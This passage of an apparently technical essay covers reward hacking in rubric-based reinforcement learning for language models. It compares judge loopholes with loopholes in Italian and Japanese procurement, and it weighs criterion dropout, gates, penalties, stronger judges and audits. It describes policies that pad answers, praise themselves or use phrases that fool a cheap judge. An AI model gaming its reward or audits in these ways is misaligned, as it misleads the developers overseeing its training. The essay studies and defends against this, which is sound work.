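| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain was 7 points, in science with the largest model. Training scores hardly changed, so dropout did not simply slow all learning. Scores improved most on criteria about substance. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, for example, dropping half the criteria raised the share of comparison criteria that the reference judge marked as met from 41.9 to 55.9 percent. Late in training, every science answer from the policy without dropout ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder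 lists.

The medical gains are less certain. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and the researchers repeated only one dropout setting. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 26.2 the first time but 23.1 when they trained it again, about the same as without dropout. That 3-point difference is as large as any medical gain in the table. The science gains for the 8-billion-parameter model are about twice that size.

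Dropout also did not stop the decline. All three large science runs peaked near step 200. By step 600, the reference score had fallen by 21.5 points without dropout, by 18.0 with 30 percent dropped and by 16.4 with 50 percent dropped. Extending training to two passes through the data did not close the gap between the runs with and without dropout, so dropout does more than delay the same decline by a few steps.

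Stopping training at the right moment, if a developer could do it, would help much more than dropout. Without dropout, the large science policy peaked at 67.5, ten points above the best dropout run's average late in training. The highest of many noisy scores slightly overstates performance, but not by ten points. Stopping early requires a reference judge or a good substitute, such as the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured between a policy's answers with and without the rubric in view. Dropout helps protect a developer who stops too late, and it adds almost no expense because it needs no extra calls to the judge.

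### Duplicate criteria and the limits of dropping

Dropping a criterion achieves little if another one rewards the same thing. If three criteria all reward the same fact and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording into blocks before training and drops a whole block at once, so the reward for that fact disappears half the time.

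With about half the criteria dropped, block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and by 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine. The 2.8-point lead depends on which runs are compared. Yang and colleagues ran each method twice on the model with that lead, and ordinary dropout was ahead by about a point in the earlier pair of runs.

Dropping 60 percent of the criteria lowered the large medical model's score to 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 it got without dropout. The researchers suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Scores vary between repeated runs, so a half-point difference is weak evidence of how much dropout is too much. Moderate randomness also worked best in Japan, though for an unrelated reason.

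The researchers also tried POW3R, which moves weight towards criteria on which answers differ. It got the lowest reference score of all the large medical runs, 27.0, and was behind the run without dropout at every checkpoint they compared. Answers may differ on a criterion because the policy is just learning to game it, in which case extra weight would speed up the gaming. However, the researchers modified the method that Tyagi and colleagues published, removing the balancing between categories and adjusting the weights immediately instead of gradually. The result is a reason for caution about weighting by disagreement, but it doesn't show how well the published method works.

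### Changing the rubric while training runs

A buyer that notices a loophole after bids arrive usually has to accept it or cancel the tender. Even small corrections can be prohibited. In the case that ANCE describes, the buyer could choose among the legal methods but not change them. It had announced that it would exclude bids equal to the cut-off, although the legal formula excluded only bids beyond it. Italy's anti-corruption authority held that the legal formula prevailed.

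The ban prevents favouritism and lets firms rely on the rule when they decide what to offer. Neither reason applies to a policy, so the developer can close a loophole as soon as it appears, and the policy will learn from the new rubric at the next training step.

Two methods do this automatically. In *DR Tulu*, a model compares the policy's answers to a question throughout training and writes new criteria that reward strengths the rubric had missed or penalize faults. The method keeps the criteria that best separate the current answers. Online rubric elicitation compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy and turns the differences into criteria.

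Which answers a method compares affects which tricks it catches. If every answer in a group now opens by praising itself, a criterion against self-praise scores them all the same, and a method that keeps only the most discriminating criteria will tend to discard it. Comparing those answers with ones from a reference policy that never picked up the habit would reveal the trick. But comparing the policy's own answers with each other can catch a trick while it is still rare.

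There is some evidence that revising rubrics helps. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly refined rubrics using answers from strong models, and training with these rubrics took longer to become harmful. However, they made the revisions before training, and the policy still eventually got worse.

Revising a rubric creates problems that a fixed rubric avoids. A model has to write the new criteria, so its biases affect the reward. If those criteria mostly ask for things that answers lack, each revision will further reward longer answers. Training scores from different weeks also stop being comparable, since a falling score may only mean that the rubric has become harder. The developer therefore needs a second rubric that never changes, or judgments made without a rubric, to see whether the answers are improving. The developer also still has to score every answer in a group with the same version of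 the rubric.

### Penalties and gates

Italian law has treated suspiciously low prices in two ways. Under the first version of its 1994 public works law, a firm whose discount was more than 20 percent above the average could still win, but according to Grosso and colleagues it had to provide a performance bond 50 percent larger than usual. From 1995, buyers could exclude such bids automatically in smaller tenders.

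A rubric can do the same with a penalty or a gate. A penalty is a negative weight that other points can offset. A gate multiplies the whole reward:

R = G × weighted share of the other criteria

where G is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Japan's ministry uses a gate of this kind when it disqualifies plans that fall short of its standard requirements, however cheap the bid.

In the warfarin rubric, advice to skip doses costs 5 points, and an otherwise complete answer with that advice outranks a harmless one. The penalty would have to exceed 14 points before the dangerous answer ranked below one that only sends the patient to a pharmacist. A gate settles the matter without any such calculation. Suppose the developer keeps the old scores but sets the dangerous answer's reward to zero:

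| What the answer does | Advantage with the 5-point penalty | Advantage with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and referral | +0.82 | +1.00 |
| Warning, referral and alternative, plus the advice to skip doses | +0.57 | −1.54 |
| Warning and alternative | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Referral only | −1.70 | −0.21 |

Training now pushes the policy away from the dangerous advice, but it pushes less hard against the weak answer in the last row. A gated answer lowers the group's mean so much that answers with ordinary faults no longer score far below it.

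Gates can also leave a policy with little to learn from. If 90 percent of its answers fail a gate, all the answers will fail in almost one in five groups of 16. Every reward in those groups is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If exactly one answer in a group passes and earns any reward, it gets an advantage of +3.87, however poor it is otherwise. Judges' mistakes also matter more, because an answer wrongly failed at any gate gets no reward. With three gates that each wrongly fail 4 percent of good answers, this would happen to about 12 percent of good answers. Gates therefore suit a few faults that are serious, uncommon and easy to recognise.

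Penalties suit faults that vary in degree, and they discourage adding more content, which most rubrics don't do. Suppose another medical claim earns 4 points whether or not it is true, but loses 10 if it is false. Adding the claim raises the expected reward only if the chance that it is false is below 40 percent. Under a rubric that only rewards inclusion, adding it always raises the reward. If the penalties are too heavy, however, the policy will learn to leave out useful but uncertain facts.

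Evidence from training supports these remedies less strongly than the arithmetic does. He et al. added criteria against self-praise, but Yang et al. point out that someone has to write such criteria for each known kind of failure, which dropout does not require. Mahmoud et al. did not test heavier penalties. A penalty for false claims also works only if the judge can recognise them, and a cheap judge often can't.

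### Paying for a better judge

The most direct remedy for a judge's mistakes is a more accurate judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a stronger judge cut the undeserved share of new credit from about two thirds or more to roughly a fifth. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for checking. Screening bids also costs buyers money. Decarolis found that screening the lowest bids in Italy protected the quality of the work but gave up a third of the initial savings.

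A developer could use both the cheap judge and the expensive one. If the expensive judge scores 5 percent of the groups of answers, the total cost roughly doubles, whereas using it for every group would raise the cost twentyfold. The same judge has to score the whole group, because otherwise an answer scored by a strict judge would lose to an equally good one scored by a lenient judge. The reward from those few groups is unlikely to outweigh the reward from the other 95 percent. They are mainly useful for showing which criteria the cheap judge gets wrong.

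The developer could then give those criteria less weight. Suppose a judge passes an answer that meets a criterion with probability t, and one that doesn't with probability e. With a weight of w, an answer that really meets the criterion gains

w × (t − e)

over one that doesn't. For a weight of 10, a t of 0.95 and an e of 0.30, a genuine answer earns 9.5 points on average and a failed attempt earns 3, so the real work is worth 6.5 points. If the policy finds a phrase that raises e to 0.90, the real work is worth only half a point, while the phrase earns 9. At that stage the criterion mostly pays for the phrase, and the developer should cut its weight or take it out until the judge can apply it properly.

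This resembles the advice from Burguet and Che's model, in which a buyer gives quality less weight if an evaluator can be bribed to inflate the quality score. As in tenders, a lower weight also reduces the reward for genuine quality. Criteria about reasoning or context are harder to check than criteria about headings, so a developer who bases weights too closely on error rates could train a model to write neat headings. The error rates also have to come from the policy's current answers, because a judge that was accurate before training may become easy to fool once the policy learns its weaknesses.

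### Bonds, exclusion and reputation

A policy has no money to lose, so a performance bond cannot deter it. Exclusion deters firms because they want to bid again. Going back to an earlier saved version is often sensible when a policy has learned to cheat, but the threat of this does not change what the policy learns in the meantime. Past-performance scoring has the same problem, because contractors in Rome improved their sites knowing their record would count in later tenders, whereas standard training adjusts a policy only for the answers it has just produced.

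Spot audits of the trained model could do part of what these remedies do for a buyer. The developer would set aside a sample of answers that never affect the reward and have stronger judges or human experts grade them with and without the rubric. The developer would then use the results to decide whether to release the model, continue training or return to an earlier version. The sample should be random, like the site inspections in Rome, because a fixed set of test questions may come to resemble the training data.

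The rarer a fault is, the larger the audit sample has to be to catch it. If 5 percent of answers contain a trick that auditors would recognise, they will find at least one case in a random sample of 100 more than 99 percent of the time. If only one answer in 200 contains the trick, they will find none in a sample of that size about 60 percent of the time.

An audit stays useful only if the policy is not trained on its results, because the policy can learn to exploit them like any other reward. Choosing among a few saved versions of the policy by their audit results can also favor versions that exploit the audit, but far less than thousands of training steps would.

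### One rubric, redesigned

Yang and colleagues print a rubric from their medical training data that has most of the faults described so far. It grades answers to a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that usually follows a pull on the arm. Several of its 16 criteria are reworded versions of the same requirement about age. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section with a particular title, a numbered list of anatomical factors, and at least two uses of each of two medical synonyms. No criterion penalises false statements, and two require a brief, focused answer, which is hard to combine with the other requirements.

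Suppose each criterion is worth one point. An accurate three-sentence answer that gives the ages but no anatomy meets about eight of them and scores 0.50. A long answer that meets all but the two brevity criteria scores 0.88, even if it also contains a false claim or harmful advice.

A redesigned version could look like this:

| Criterion | Effect |
|---|---|
| Says that the injury is most common from about 1 to 4 years | +5 |
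| Gives the peak age of 2 to 3 | +3 |
| Says that it is very rare after about 7 | +2 |
| Explains why the risk falls with age | +2 |
| Contains nothing beyond the age pattern and its cause | +3 |
| Makes a false medical claim | −5 |
| Gate: gives an age range | Reward is 0 if the answer fails |
| Gate: does not tell anyone to pull the child's arm | Reward is 0 if the answer fails |

The revised rubric has no duplicate criteria and doesn't require particular wording. Each positive criterion contains only one requirement, because judges often give full credit for "A and B" when a response meets only one of them. The first gate prevents a blank response from earning points for avoiding mistakes.

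Here is how four answers would do in one GRPO group:

| Answer | Original reward | Advantage | New reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 0.50 | −1.73 | 0.90 | +0.87 |
| Long and accurate | 0.88 | +0.58 | 0.85 | +0.73 |
| Long, with a false claim | 0.88 | +0.58 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| Long, and tells the parent to pull the arm | 0.88 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.64 |

The original rubric would train the policy away from the only answer that gives the parent just what they asked for. The new rubric ranks the four answers sensibly, but the one with the false claim still gets a slightly positive advantage because the gated answer lowers the mean. Once the policy stops giving the harmful advice, leaving only the first three answers, the false claim's advantage falls to −1.40.

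If the developer also used dropout, it should apply only to the four smaller positive criteria. The age range, the penalty and the gates should count at every step. Yang and colleagues suggest protecting criteria this way as an extension but have not tried it. Dropout would probably add little here, because so few criteria are left to drop and none duplicates another.

The penalty is the criterion most likely to fail, because a cheap judge may not notice a false claim. The developer could have a stronger judge mark that criterion on a sample of groups. The developer could then train one policy on each version of the rubric and have reference judges compare the policies' answers without seeing either version.
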